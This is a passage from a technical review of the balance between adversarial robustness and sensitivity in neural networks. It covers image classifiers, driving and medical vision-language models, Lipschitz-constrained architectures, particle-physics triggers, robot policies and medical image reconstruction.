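| Defence against few-pixel changes | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean distance 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Every robust network did worse than the ordinary one on every kind of edit. The network adversarially trained at 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at that size, measured against the original labels, but it agreed with people on none of the edited digits. The figures in the 0.3 column are lower than those in the 0.4 column because a smaller edit is less likely to change a network's answer, even when it changes people's answers. The 0.3 column is based on only about 21 images, so each image counts for almost 5 percentage points. Some networks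 also faced a kind of change they had not been trained to resist.

Networks with certificates have the same fault. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proof that at least 87% of its test answers were correct and would stay the same under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. People saw a new digit in 37% of the 100 automated edits of that size and in 88% of the hand-made edits. The network kept the original label on 96% of the automated edits and agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-made edits, it agreed with people on 12%, where guessing would give 10%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the wrong answer for many of these images. A network that never changed its answer would have agreed with people about as often on both sets.

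### The effect of the training radius

Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks on worst-case perturbations of different sizes, from 0 to 0.4 per pixel. The larger the perturbations used in training, the less the networks agreed with people on the edited digits. Even networks trained on perturbations below 0.1 agreed with people less than an ordinary network did.

A network trained at a radius of 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% against perturbations of 0.3, so its protection ended close to the training size. Yet it still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did on edits of 0.3 or more. An engineer who chooses a cautious training radius may therefore still lose some sensitivity to larger changes.

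This result concerns the network's final answer, while Jacobsen and colleagues studied the scores behind it. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which robust training had the opposite effect on the scores, making it harder to find images of different classes with nearly the same scores. A robust network may retain more information about an image and still place the class boundary too far from it.

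### Overly robust features

Excessive invariance hardly affects accuracy on ordinary test digits, so it can go unnoticed. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and those with different labels are so far apart that training at 0.3 never requires a network to give one image two labels. The edited digits would create such conflicts, but they aren't in the dataset.

For a network to also do well on new test digits, the data must contain features that predict the class and survive large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues call these features overly robust when people don't use them to decide the class. One example is the number of bright pixels. In MNIST, it is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 per pixel don't destroy it. But across all the ways people can write digits, it is presumably a very poor clue to which digit an image shows.

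They explain the effect with an artificial task that has two classes, +1 and −1, and two inputs. The defining input is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign gives the correct class. The shortcut input is +1 or −1. Outside the dataset, the shortcut matches the class only slightly more often than chance, for example in 50.5% of cases. In the dataset, it matches in about 95% of cases because whoever collected the data removed unusual examples.

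A perturbation of 0.99 can reverse the sign of the defining input but not of the shortcut. A classifier that has to withstand such perturbations must rely on the shortcut, and its robust accuracy on the dataset is about 95%. But an attacker can make the classifier wrong every time, because any perturbation above 0.5 can change the correct answer while the classifier's answer stays the same.

The task also includes weak clues, like those in Tsipras and colleagues' task, that make a classifier trained only for accuracy easy to fool. The same dataset can thus produce a network that is too robust or not robust enough, depending on the training.

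If engineers know that a feature is irrelevant, they can vary it at random in the training data so that it no longer predicts the class. Tramèr and colleagues did this by rotating and shifting digits during adversarial training. This made high robust accuracy at large perturbations harder to reach, as it should be when some of those perturbations change the correct answer. The networks also agreed with people more often on the 0.4 edits, but those trained for large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network.

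The study's main limitation is that it covers only small images of digits, from the MNIST dataset. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks were robust to large perturbations. The table includes only edits that had already convinced people that the digit had changed, so it doesn't show how often such failures would occur in use. Forty people made all the judgements, and one researcher who was trying to change the digit made the most damaging edits.

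### Tests on photographs

The evidence for photographs is less direct. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) shows two CIFAR-100 images that changed class for both people and the network when each pixel value was changed by at most 8/255. A house became a road, and a sea became a mountain. A standard robustness test would still count "house" as the correct label for the first image. These are only two selected images, but Bartoldson and colleagues found similar cases in CIFAR-10.

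Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared 60 people with four robust ImageNet classifiers, adversarially trained at 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers disagreed. For example, one might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. Ten people chose between the two classes for each picture. The other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each classifier predicted it only 49% to 51% of the time.

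The experiment's design largely explains the classifiers' low figures. When two classifiers disagree and a person has to pick one of their answers, exactly one classifier matches the person, so the average must be 50%. The figures do show that none of the four classifiers was much closer to people than the others. For a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

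All these classifiers were robust, so the comparison can't show whether robust training increased or reduced their agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with a robust classifier when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Robust training can therefore improve agreement with people on some images and reduce it on others.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) used an algorithm to change CIFAR-10 images by a Euclidean distance of about 16 without changing the network's answer. The images turned into coloured noise, but the network's confidence stayed near 100%. An independently trained network recognised only 48.5% of them. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful. Only five people took part in a pilot test, so most of the evidence that the images were unrecognisable comes from the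 second network.

### When a stable score means that the input is ignored

A model that ignores its input can look robust, just as a constant function does. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong et al., 2025) tested this possibility with vision-language models, which give text answers to written questions about images. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions on 19,200 camera frames, covering what other road users are doing, what they will do next, and how the car should act.

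Twelve models answered driving questions with clean images, with images damaged in 15 ways, such as by fog, blur or a failed camera, and with no usable image. A language model graded the answers out of 100. On planning questions, GPT-4o scored 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 with damaged ones and 73.2 with none, so its steady score under damage may reflect how little it used the images rather than robustness. The damage did hide useful information, since people's score on questions about the car's own movement fell from 69.5 to 54.1.

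A model can score well without using the images if some answers are much more common than others. Xie and colleagues took their questions from a dataset in which 78.6% of the answers about the car's movement were "going straight". A model that always gave this answer would be right 78.6% of the time, even in fog or with the camera switched off. The researchers made the answers more balanced, but the questions still contained clues, such as which camera had captured an object and where it was in the frame.

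Removing the image helps distinguish a robust network from one that ignores its input. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about what a road user is doing. Each had three options, so guessing would give about 33%.

| Model | Clean image | No image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
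| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion parameters) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People reached 93.3% accuracy with clean images. The two Qwen2-VL models were almost equally accurate with clean images, but only the larger one depended on the images. Staying accurate in fog would therefore be evidence that the larger model is robust, but very little evidence that the smaller one is.

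Equal accuracy with and without an image doesn't prove that a model ignored the image, because it may have got different questions right in each case. Researchers also need to check the individual answers. Xie and colleagues checked those of LLaVA-1.5 and found that it answered "going ahead" under every kind of image damage, whatever the image showed.

Most models also became less accurate when the question mentioned that the image was damaged, partly because some replied that they couldn't tell from it. In a car, that reply is safer than a confident guess, even though it lowers the score.

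### Later tests of driving models

*GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) found that the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-1.6, stayed within about 2 percentage points whether the image was intact, blurred or missing. Three stronger models did use the image, losing 11 to 17 points without it, but they lost only 1 to 4 points when it was blurred. This tolerance of blur counts as robustness only if the lost details didn't matter.

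A model's accuracy can rise when the image gets worse, while its uncertainty becomes less informative. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models under glare, fog, motion blur and partly covered lenses. On one set of questions, the accuracy of DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving, rose from 35.3% to between 36.3% and 37.7%. But the probability that a wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a right one fell from 61.6% to between 54.9% and 59.7%, where 50% is chance.

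These tests damage or remove information, but a test of sensitivity has to change the image in a way that can alter the correct answer. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) added fog, rain or snow to 24 photographs taken in clear weather, then asked six models questions such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. The models changed between 13.4% and 39.3% of their answers, averaging 29.2%. Moondream, which changed the fewest, tended to say "yes" regardless. Across all the weather questions, it was right 76.0% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" but only 46.5% of the time when it was "no".

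The share of changed answers measures gain rather than sensitivity. A higher share is not always better, because some questions have the same correct answer in any weather, and a changed answer can be wrong.

### Medical images and missing evidence

Medical models have a similar weakness. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) averaged the results of yes/no questions over 21 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy was 76.2% with the patient's image, 54.0% with a black image and 56.0% with a random one, so the models did use the image. But their average confidence was slightly higher with a random image (0.90) than with the correct one (0.87). They also kept 61.9% of their answers when given a random image, though two unrelated sets of yes/no answers would agree about half the time.

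Swapping the whole image changes much more than the disease. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more precise test that erases only the lesion. Erasing can leave visible traces, and a model might react to those instead, so the test also includes a matching edit on the same image that leaves the lesion in place. The model's answer should stay the same after this second edit. Doctors who don't know which images have been edited also need to confirm that no sign of the disease remains after the lesion is erased.

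A model that lacks the evidence to answer a question should often abstain. For example, a single frame may show a car clearly but not whether it is moving. In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) built pairs of inputs for the same question, one with enough evidence to answer it and one without. A model passes if it answers the first correctly and abstains on the second. Five models answered between 30% and 71% of the questions when the evidence was missing. On questions about motion, Qwen3-VL was right 83.2% of the time when it had enough evidence, but it passed only 1.1% of the pairs because it almost never abstained.

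Training on such pairs raised the share of pairs that Qwen3-VL passed, across all question types, from 17.4% to 82.9%, and reduced its share of unsupported answers from 50.7% to 1.7%. Another model, Gemma 4, went from passing 44.4% of pairs to 81.2%. The test scenes were new, but they came from the same dataset and the researchers had removed the evidence in the same way as in the training data, so the models may do less well when evidence is missing for other reasons. These 2026 driving results cover only models with up to 12 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

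## How is a chosen balance trained into a network?

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Engineers can set the balance between robustness and sensitivity by changing the loss, or by building the network so that its gain always stays within a chosen range.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

Ordinary training reduces the average loss on the training inputs as they are. Adversarial training instead reduces the average of

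max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all perturbations δ of size ε or less,

where x is a training input, y is its correct answer and ℓ is the loss. The radius ε sets the balance. At ε = 0 this is ordinary training, and a larger ε pushes the network to keep its answer over a larger distance.

Finding the worst perturbation exactly takes too long, so the software searches for a harmful one. The fastest method takes a single step of size ε, as in the brain-tumour test by Pagonis and colleagues. A slower method takes several smaller steps and recalculates the harmful direction after each. Either search can miss the worst perturbation, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, adversarial training does not guarantee robustness.

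Training with too large a radius ε makes the network excessively invariant. In the CT example, a healthy slice and the same slice with a faint nodule are 1,300 HU apart. If ε is above 650 HU, the slice halfway between them lies within ε of both, so training penalizes the network there whether it answers "no nodule" or "nodule". When healthy scans are far more common, answering "no nodule" there gives a lower loss. As ε approaches 1,300 HU, the network learns to miss the nodule itself. The radius should stay below half the distance to the nearest input with a different correct answer, but engineers seldom know that distance.

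The loss that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, known as TRADES, has a weight β as well as a radius. It reduces the average of

ℓ(f(x), y) + β × max d(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where d measures the difference between two outputs and the maximum again covers all perturbations up to size ε. The first term penalises wrong answers on unchanged inputs. The second penalises any change in the output, even if the original output was wrong. At β = 0 only accuracy counts, while a very large β favours a constant function, for which the second term is zero. Neither β nor ε distinguishes between directions, so within the radius the loss treats a nodule like noise.

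Training a network for robustness usually lowers its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. In CIFAR-10 tests reported in *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training reduced this accuracy from 92.95% to 86.99%, but raised accuracy under attack, at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, from 0.28% to 61.88%.

### The accuracy cost for robots

A few points of accuracy can matter more in a robot than in an image test. Earlier work had found that adversarial training made robots perform worse overall. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models on three tasks to see whether larger networks and newer training methods had changed this.

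In the first task, a network steered a simulated car by predicting the road's curvature from a camera image. The researchers trained several designs at radii from 0 to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Each network then drove 200 times in summer and winter conditions, which the training data covered, and 200 times in unfamiliar autumn or night conditions. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter drives without leaving the road. No network trained at the larger radii could drive safely, and adversarial training also caused more crashes in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. A steering network has to respond in proportion to a bend, so it can't lower its gain much without steering too little.

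The second task was to recognise three hand gestures that control a robot. Earlier experiments suggested that the robot needed an accuracy above 90%. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

| Training radius | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at a radius of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| 8 | 51.8% | 60.7% |

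Robust accuracy exceeds ordinary accuracy in the last two rows because the researchers measured ordinary accuracy on different images, a new set collected to resemble real use. Training at a radius of 8 made the network less robust at radius 8 than training at 4 did, because the network no longer learned the task well.

Network size and training method made a large difference. The largest network, a vision transformer with 304 million parameters, reached 88.9% ordinary and 89.7% robust accuracy after training at a radius of 8 with a method that also perturbs the network's weights. The same network reached only 85.9% ordinary accuracy with ordinary training, so robust training did not reduce its accuracy. But a much smaller transformer with ordinary training had the best ordinary accuracy, 94.1%.

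In the third task, a robot chose one of seven movements from 541 laser distance readings. The researchers trained it with a method that proves a required response, namely that the robot never drives forward when the readings show an obstacle. The robot needed about 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell from 83–85% to 76–79% under the two milder definitions of an obstacle and to 52–54% under the strictest.

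Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness. Their results are now four years old and come from small datasets, such as one of about 2,000 gesture images. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on generated images in 2024 had an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% on CIFAR-10, so the loss can be much smaller when data and computing power are plentiful, which they seldom are for a new robot task.

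### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

A 1-Lipschitz network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, usually because each of its layers does. Its certified radius is therefore M/√2, where M is the margin.

Brau and colleagues describe several ways to keep a layer within the limit. Many of them make its weight matrix W orthogonal, so that multiplying by W preserves lengths. A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix makes W only approximately orthogonal, because training must also reduce the rest of the loss. A formula can instead turn unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. For example, exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. In a layer with two inputs, this matrix is always a rotation, and training changes only the angle. The training algorithm can also take only steps that lead from one orthogonal matrix to another. Formulas and restricted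 steps enforce the limit exactly, apart from rounding errors, but they add computation to training.

Restricting the layers isn't enough, because a 1-Lipschitz network can have tiny margins and therefore useless certificates. The loss has to reward larger margins. A common choice is

ℓ(x, y) = t × cross-entropy(softmax((F(x) − m·e_y)/t), y).

Here F(x) is the list of class scores, and e_y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the offset m lowers the correct class's score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the cross-entropy loss described earlier. The number t is called the temperature. With two classes, the loss simplifies to

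ℓ = t × log(1 + e^((m − M)/t)),

where M is now the correct class's score minus the other score, and is negative if the network is wrong.

The offset m sets a target for the margin M. With m = √2 × ε, the loss treats an example whose certified radius is exactly ε as if it were on the boundary between the classes. The temperature t determines how much each example influences training. As M increases, the loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + e^((M − m)/t)). The table gives this rate for two examples when m = 0.2, the offset for a radius of 0.141.

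| Temperature | Correct, with a margin of 1 | Wrong, with a margin of −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

At a temperature of 0.1, training works almost entirely on the misclassified example. At 10, raising the margin of either example lowers the loss by nearly the same amount, so training will leave one difficult image misclassified if this lets it raise the margins of two easy ones. The certified radii of the easy images then grow while accuracy falls. At very high temperatures, training in effect maximizes the average margin. Béthune and colleagues showed that a classifier chosen for its average certified radius can be wrong almost half the time.

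Some newer losses partly avoid this drawback. Brau and colleagues describe one that reduces the reward for images whose margin is already well above the target, so that training can concentrate on the rest. Adding training images from an image generator has also raised certified robust accuracy, by up to 8 percentage points.

### Choosing the constant by calibration

Dividing the scores by the temperature t has the same effect on the probabilities as multiplying the network's Lipschitz constant L by 1/t. Chiron and colleagues therefore omit the temperature and vary L instead. Rescaling a finished network does not change its certified radius, but changing L during training changes what the network learns. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results without an offset.

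| L | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack, distance 0.5 | Certified robust accuracy, distance 0.141 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

Going from 128 to 4, equivalent to a 32-fold rise in temperature, lowers accuracy by about 10 points and raises certified robust accuracy from almost nothing to 62.1%. Going from 4 to 1 makes all three figures worse. The network misclassifies many more images, and the larger radii of the images it still classifies correctly don't make up for this, at least at these distances.

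Their method, Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), chooses L automatically by making the network calibrated. A calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. After each pass through the training data, the software uses a separate tenth of the images to find T, the number that, when the scores are divided by it, best matches confidence to accuracy. It then replaces L with L/T. For example, if L is 40 and the network is overconfident, with T = 1.25, L becomes 32. When T settles at 1, L stops changing. The researchers then fix L and continue training with all the images.

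On CIFAR-10, L settled near 34.7, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of each other. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.79 percentage points, compared with 4.72 for an ordinary network. Ordinary accuracy was 86.6% and certified robust accuracy was 34.5%, although another table in the paper gives 25.8% for the same data and L. An offset of 3 moved the balance towards robustness. Ordinary accuracy fell to 76.9%, certified accuracy rose to 63.1%, and the network remained well calibrated.

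Chiron and colleagues call the calibrated value of L a principled balance between accuracy and robustness. It is a convenient default, but calibration uses only ordinary images, so it doesn't account for how much noise a system will meet or how small a change it must notice. The value also depends on the task and the amount of data. It was 14.7 for a harder image collection and 5.2 for CIFAR-10 with only 1,000 training images. For a safety-critical system, engineers would still have to choose the offset based on the system's requirements.

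A limit on the Lipschitz constant, however chosen, applies equally to every direction and sets no minimum response.

### Setting the smallest and largest gain

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi designed a network with two settings, α and β, that fix both sides of the bi-Lipschitz condition. The smallest gain is α, and the largest is α + β.

In the one-input case, the design starts with a bowl-shaped function F(y), computed by a neural network, whose slope rises by at least 1/β for every unit increase in y. Given an input x, the software finds the y where the slope of F equals x. If x rises by 1, y can't rise by more than β, because that would raise the slope by more than 1. It also can't fall, because the slope increases with y. The network returns y + αx, so its gain always lies between α and α + β.

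For example, with α = 0 and β = 50, F(y) = y²/100 has a slope of y/50. The slope equals x when y = 50x, so the network returns exactly 50x.

The researchers used the same function, y = 50x, to test how much of the permitted gain a network can use. A network with perfect control should fit the function as soon as its limit reaches 50, and theirs did. An ordinary constrained network, which divides each layer's weights by their spectral norm, fitted it only once the limit was about 100. An engineer who set that network's limit at 50 would get too weak a response. Setting it at 100 would restore the response but halve every certified radius.

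A second test used a function that jumps by 1 at x = 0. A network with a finite gain limit cannot reproduce a jump, so its best approximation has the maximum allowed gain there. The table shows the largest measured gain as a share of the limit.

| Design | Limit of 5 | Limit of 10 | Limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by spectral norms | 80.1% | 68.9% | 32.5% |
| Lipschitz monotone network | 100.0% | 98.5% | 26.0% |
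| BiLipNet | 98.0% | 58.9% | 6.8% |
| Kinoshita and Toyoizumi | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The other designs control gain layer by layer and use less of it as the limit rises. But both tests involve only one input, so they don't show how tight the limits would be for a network that reads CT scans.

A single pass through this design takes roughly ten times as much computation as in an ordinary network, because the software has to solve a small optimisation problem for every input. If the software stops the optimisation early, the upper limit is still proven, but only experiments support the lower limit. The basic version also can't represent every function. With one input, it can represent only rising functions, and with two, it can't rotate its inputs by 90 degrees. A variant applies the limits only to chosen inputs, which removes much of this restriction and takes less computation. It also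 suits safety requirements better, because a braking command needs a minimum response to a shrinking gap but not to sensor noise.

There is little evidence that the lower limit helps in practice. When the researchers added their design to an existing method for flagging unfamiliar images, the method's score for distinguishing pictures of clothes from pictures of letters rose from 0.900 to 0.964, where 0.5 is chance. But they set α to 0 for this test, so the improvement didn't come from a guaranteed minimum gain.

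### Different limits for different inputs

The LHCb experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses networks that combine an overall limit on gain with a required direction for some inputs. Its detector records particle collisions about 30 million times a second, far more than it can store, so a software filter keeps about 100,000 of these events per second and discards the rest. Delaney, Schulte and colleagues describe the networks that went into operation in the filter's second stage in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*. Events that the filter wrongly discards can't be recovered, although the filter isn't safety-critical because its mistakes don't endanger lives.

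The networks identify particles that contain a beauty quark. These particles typically fly about a centimetre before they decay, and their decay products tend to have high momentum at right angles to the beam. One network takes pairs of tracks as input, and the other takes groups of three. Both are small, with four hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons, because they must process data as fast as the detector produces it.

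The detector's calibration drifts and its resolution is finite, so a network's inputs can change even when the collision is the same. The researchers set the limit on gain to account for this. They first rescaled the inputs to similar ranges. For each network, they then chose the limit that let it find the most beauty particles while keeping its score steady when inputs moved within the detector's resolution. The limit for the two-track network was 1.75, so a calibration error that shifts one rescaled input by 0.02 can move the score by at most 0.035.

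The required directions are based on physics: a beauty particle is more likely when momentum across the beam is higher or when tracks clearly miss the collision point. The two-track network's score can therefore never fall when any of four such inputs rises and all other inputs stay the same. Its other five inputs have no required direction. In the three-track network, 7 of the 17 inputs have a required direction.

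Limiting how much a network's score can change with an input makes it easy to ensure that the score never falls as that input rises. If the score changes by at most λ per unit of the input, adding λ times the input to the score gives a slope between 0 and 2λ.

Delaney and colleagues compared the two-track network with an unconstrained one of the same size on simulated decays of a type that neither had seen in training. The constrained network kept more of the particles that had flown unusually far and about as many of the others. This matters because an undiscovered particle might also fly far, and the training data contain no examples of it. At the longest distances, the constrained network's detection rate dropped somewhat too, because some inputs that have no required direction look more like background there.

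Requiring the response to go in a particular direction doesn't guarantee a minimum response. The researchers also cut off each input at five standard deviations from its average, so the networks can't distinguish between values beyond that point. Both choices are reasonable for this filter but might not be for a safety-critical system.

### Different gain in different parts of a system

A system that repairs faulty sensor data has to detect faults and then remove their effects. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (Altinses and Schwung, 2026) describes a system that does these jobs in separate parts with very different gains. The system monitors industrial robots through a camera and motion sensors. An encoder turns the readings into features, a detector checks the features for faults, and a corrector replaces faulty features with repaired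 ones.

They train the encoder only on clean data and then freeze it. Training it to produce clean features from faulty data would mask the faults from the detector. The encoder uses mainly convolutional layers, in which each output depends on a small patch of the input, so a local fault changes a few features strongly. In a layer that connects every input to every output, the same fault would change all the features slightly and be harder to spot.

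A second stage of training balances two losses. For clean features z and faulty features z′, the detection loss is

max(0, 0.5 − ‖z − z′‖),

which is zero only when the two sets of features are at least 0.5 apart. This requires a minimum gain. If a fault changes the input by 0.25, the features can't move by 0.5 unless the gain in that direction is at least 2. The correction loss is the squared distance between the corrector's outputs for the faulty and the clean features, so it favours low gain.

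The ratio of the two weights sets the balance. When detection had by far the larger weight, the system classified 98% of cases correctly but corrected them less accurately. When correction had by far the larger weight, the correction error was lowest but detection accuracy fell to 84.5%. With about equal weights, detection accuracy stayed above 91%. So the separate parts reduce the conflict between detection and correction but don't remove it.

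In the main detection test, the system recognised 99.9% of clean data as clean, but it mistook 15.9% of sensor faults and 13.9% of camera faults for clean data. The missed faults were mostly small and resembled normal variation. In the proposed factory system, data that the detector judges clean skip the corrector, so these faults would remain in the data.

After training, the estimated gain was above 2.0 for the detector and about 0.01 for the corrector. The corrector's estimate probably doesn't describe its response to real differences between the robot's states. A corrector with a true Lipschitz constant of 0.01 would return almost the same features for every state, which is excessive invariance, but the system reconstructed the readings well, with an error 37% lower than the best competing method on one dataset.

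The method doesn't guarantee either gain. It triples the training steps for layers that should be sensitive and caps the overall size of each step. The cap limits only how far the weights move at a time, so many small steps can still produce a large gain, although Altinses and Schwung treat the cap as a bound on gain. The measures still reduced the reconstruction error on the same dataset from 0.00645 to 0.00523. All three datasets came from detailed simulations of industrial robots with artificial faults, and at least one of the two data sources was always intact. If a fault affected the camera and the motion sensors together, the corrector would have much less intact data to use.

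### Training on paired examples

Unlike the methods so far, PAIR-VLA shows the network examples of which changes matter and which don't. *What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces it for vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The robot's task is to pick up a named object and put it on a plate while other objects lie nearby.

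The robot learns by trial and error and receives a reward when it succeeds. During training, the software makes two altered versions of each camera image o. In the first, o₁, it replaces the background and removes irrelevant objects, so the robot should act as before. In the second, o₂, it moves or turns the target object, so the robot may have to act differently.

The model gives a probability distribution over possible actions, written π(o). The method compares distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. It adds two terms to the standard loss:

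L_inv = average of KL(π(o) ‖ π(o₁))

L_sens = −average of min(c, KL(π(o) ‖ π(o₂)))

total loss = standard loss + α × L_inv + β × L_sens.

The first term penalises a change in the actions when only the background has changed. The second has a minus sign, so it rewards a change when the target has moved. The cap c limits how much reward the model can earn by making its actions very different. In both terms, training treats the distribution for the altered image as fixed and adjusts only the one for the original.

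The weights α and β set the balance, and engineers have to tune them for each model. For OpenVLA, the researchers used α = 1, β = 0.2 and c = 0.8. For a second model, π0.5, they used α = 4, β = 4 and c = 0.08, because the two models represent actions differently and their divergences have different scales.

They tested the robots with new table textures, lighting and target positions, and with more clutter. Compared with standard training, the average success rate rose from 77.90% to 87.00% for OpenVLA and from 46.25% to 62.87% for π0.5. The table shows what each term contributed for π0.5.

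| Training | Texture | Lighting | Target position | Clutter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.5% | 28.5% | 56.5% | 36.5% | 46.3% |
| With L_inv only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 67.9% | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| With L_sens only | 64.0% | 33.5% | 53.3% | 41.1% | 48.0% |
| With both | 80.2% | 51.7% | 69.4% | 50.2% | 62.9% |

The robustness term alone added 12.61 points on average, and the sensitivity term alone added 1.73. Adding the sensitivity term to the robustness term gained another 4 points, mostly with new textures and lighting.

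On its own, the sensitivity term slightly reduced success when the target was in a new position, even though it was trained on changes in target position. This is probably because the term rewards any change in the actions, right or wrong. It makes the network respond more strongly to a chosen kind of input change, but the network still has to learn the correct response from the task reward. The robustness term doesn't have this problem, because the correct response to a new background is known: the actions should stay the same.

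Some of the benefit extended to changes that the pairs didn't include. Success under new lighting rose from 28.5% to 51.7%, even though the training never varied the lighting. In another test, the researchers made the pairs from different camera angles, up to 20 degrees. The method made almost no difference within that range, but at 28 degrees, success was 32.9% with it and 20.6% without it.

The method adds no computation once the robot is in use, but someone must know which changes matter and be able to produce them. Peng and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, where the software records exactly which pixels belong to the target and can move it. With a real camera, another program would have to find the target in each image, and its mistakes could remove the target from an image that the robot is being trained to treat as unchanged.

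## What balance does medical image reconstruction need?

Software calculates CT and MRI images from the scanner's measurements, and hospitals increasingly use neural networks for this step. A mistake here affects all later work with the image, including radiologists' readings and automated nodule detection.

### From measurements to an image

A CT scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam passes through the body from many directions. An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, the strengths of the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the image. For both, the measurements y depend on the image x through

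y = Ax + noise,

where the matrix A describes the scanner.

Hospitals often collect fewer measurements than the image has pixels, to shorten the scan or reduce the radiation dose. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical MRI example with 65,536 pixels and 16,384 measurements. Adding any of 49,152 independent patterns to the image would leave these measurements unchanged. The patterns span the kernel of A, the matrix that maps an image to its measurements. Many different images fit the measurements equally well, so the software needs further assumptions to choose one.

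Classical methods use assumptions that people wrote down. Total-variation minimization, for example, favors images made of even areas with few edges. A network learns its assumptions from pairs of measurements and good images. One common design calculates a rough image with a standard formula and cleans it up with a network called a U-Net. Other designs alternate the clean-up with steps that adjust the image to match the measurements more closely.

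A reconstruction network can remove real features from an image or add false ones. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) reproduces published examples of both. One network added a groove to the surface of a brain, and another removed the signs of a torn meniscus from an image of a knee. A missing lesion can delay treatment, and an invented one can lead to an unnecessary biopsy or operation.

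Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration call such errors hallucinations if they are plausible enough to be believed. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) argue that a network could harm more patients than an older method even if it makes fewer serious errors. Radiologists recognise the streaks that older methods leave when data are missing, and they can switch off a smoothing filter if they suspect it is hiding a lesion. In one of the paper's CT examples, a network working from a quarter of the data added two loops of bowel. The loops looked normal, and only a comparison with an image made from the full data, which nobody has in everyday use, exposed them.

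### The limit on gain

Suppose two images, one with a lesion and one without, differ by D, and their measurements differ by m. If a network recovers each image to within an error e, its two outputs must be at least D − 2e apart. Its gain between the two sets of measurements is therefore at least

(D − 2e)/m.

With D = 1, m = 0.01 and e = 0.1, the gain is at least 80. Noise of size 0.01 can then turn the healthy patient's measurements into the ill patient's, so the network's image will show a lesion that isn't there, and the opposite noise will make the image omit a real one.

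Gottschling and colleagues proved a version of this limit for every continuous reconstruction method, whether or not it uses a network. Lowering the gain only replaces one error with another. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 10 gets at least one of the two images wrong by 0.45 or more, by the same argument as for the braking command.

If the lesion lies entirely in the kernel, m is zero and no gain is high enough to recover it. The network receives the same measurements for both patients, so it returns the same image. Training determines whether that image contains the lesion.

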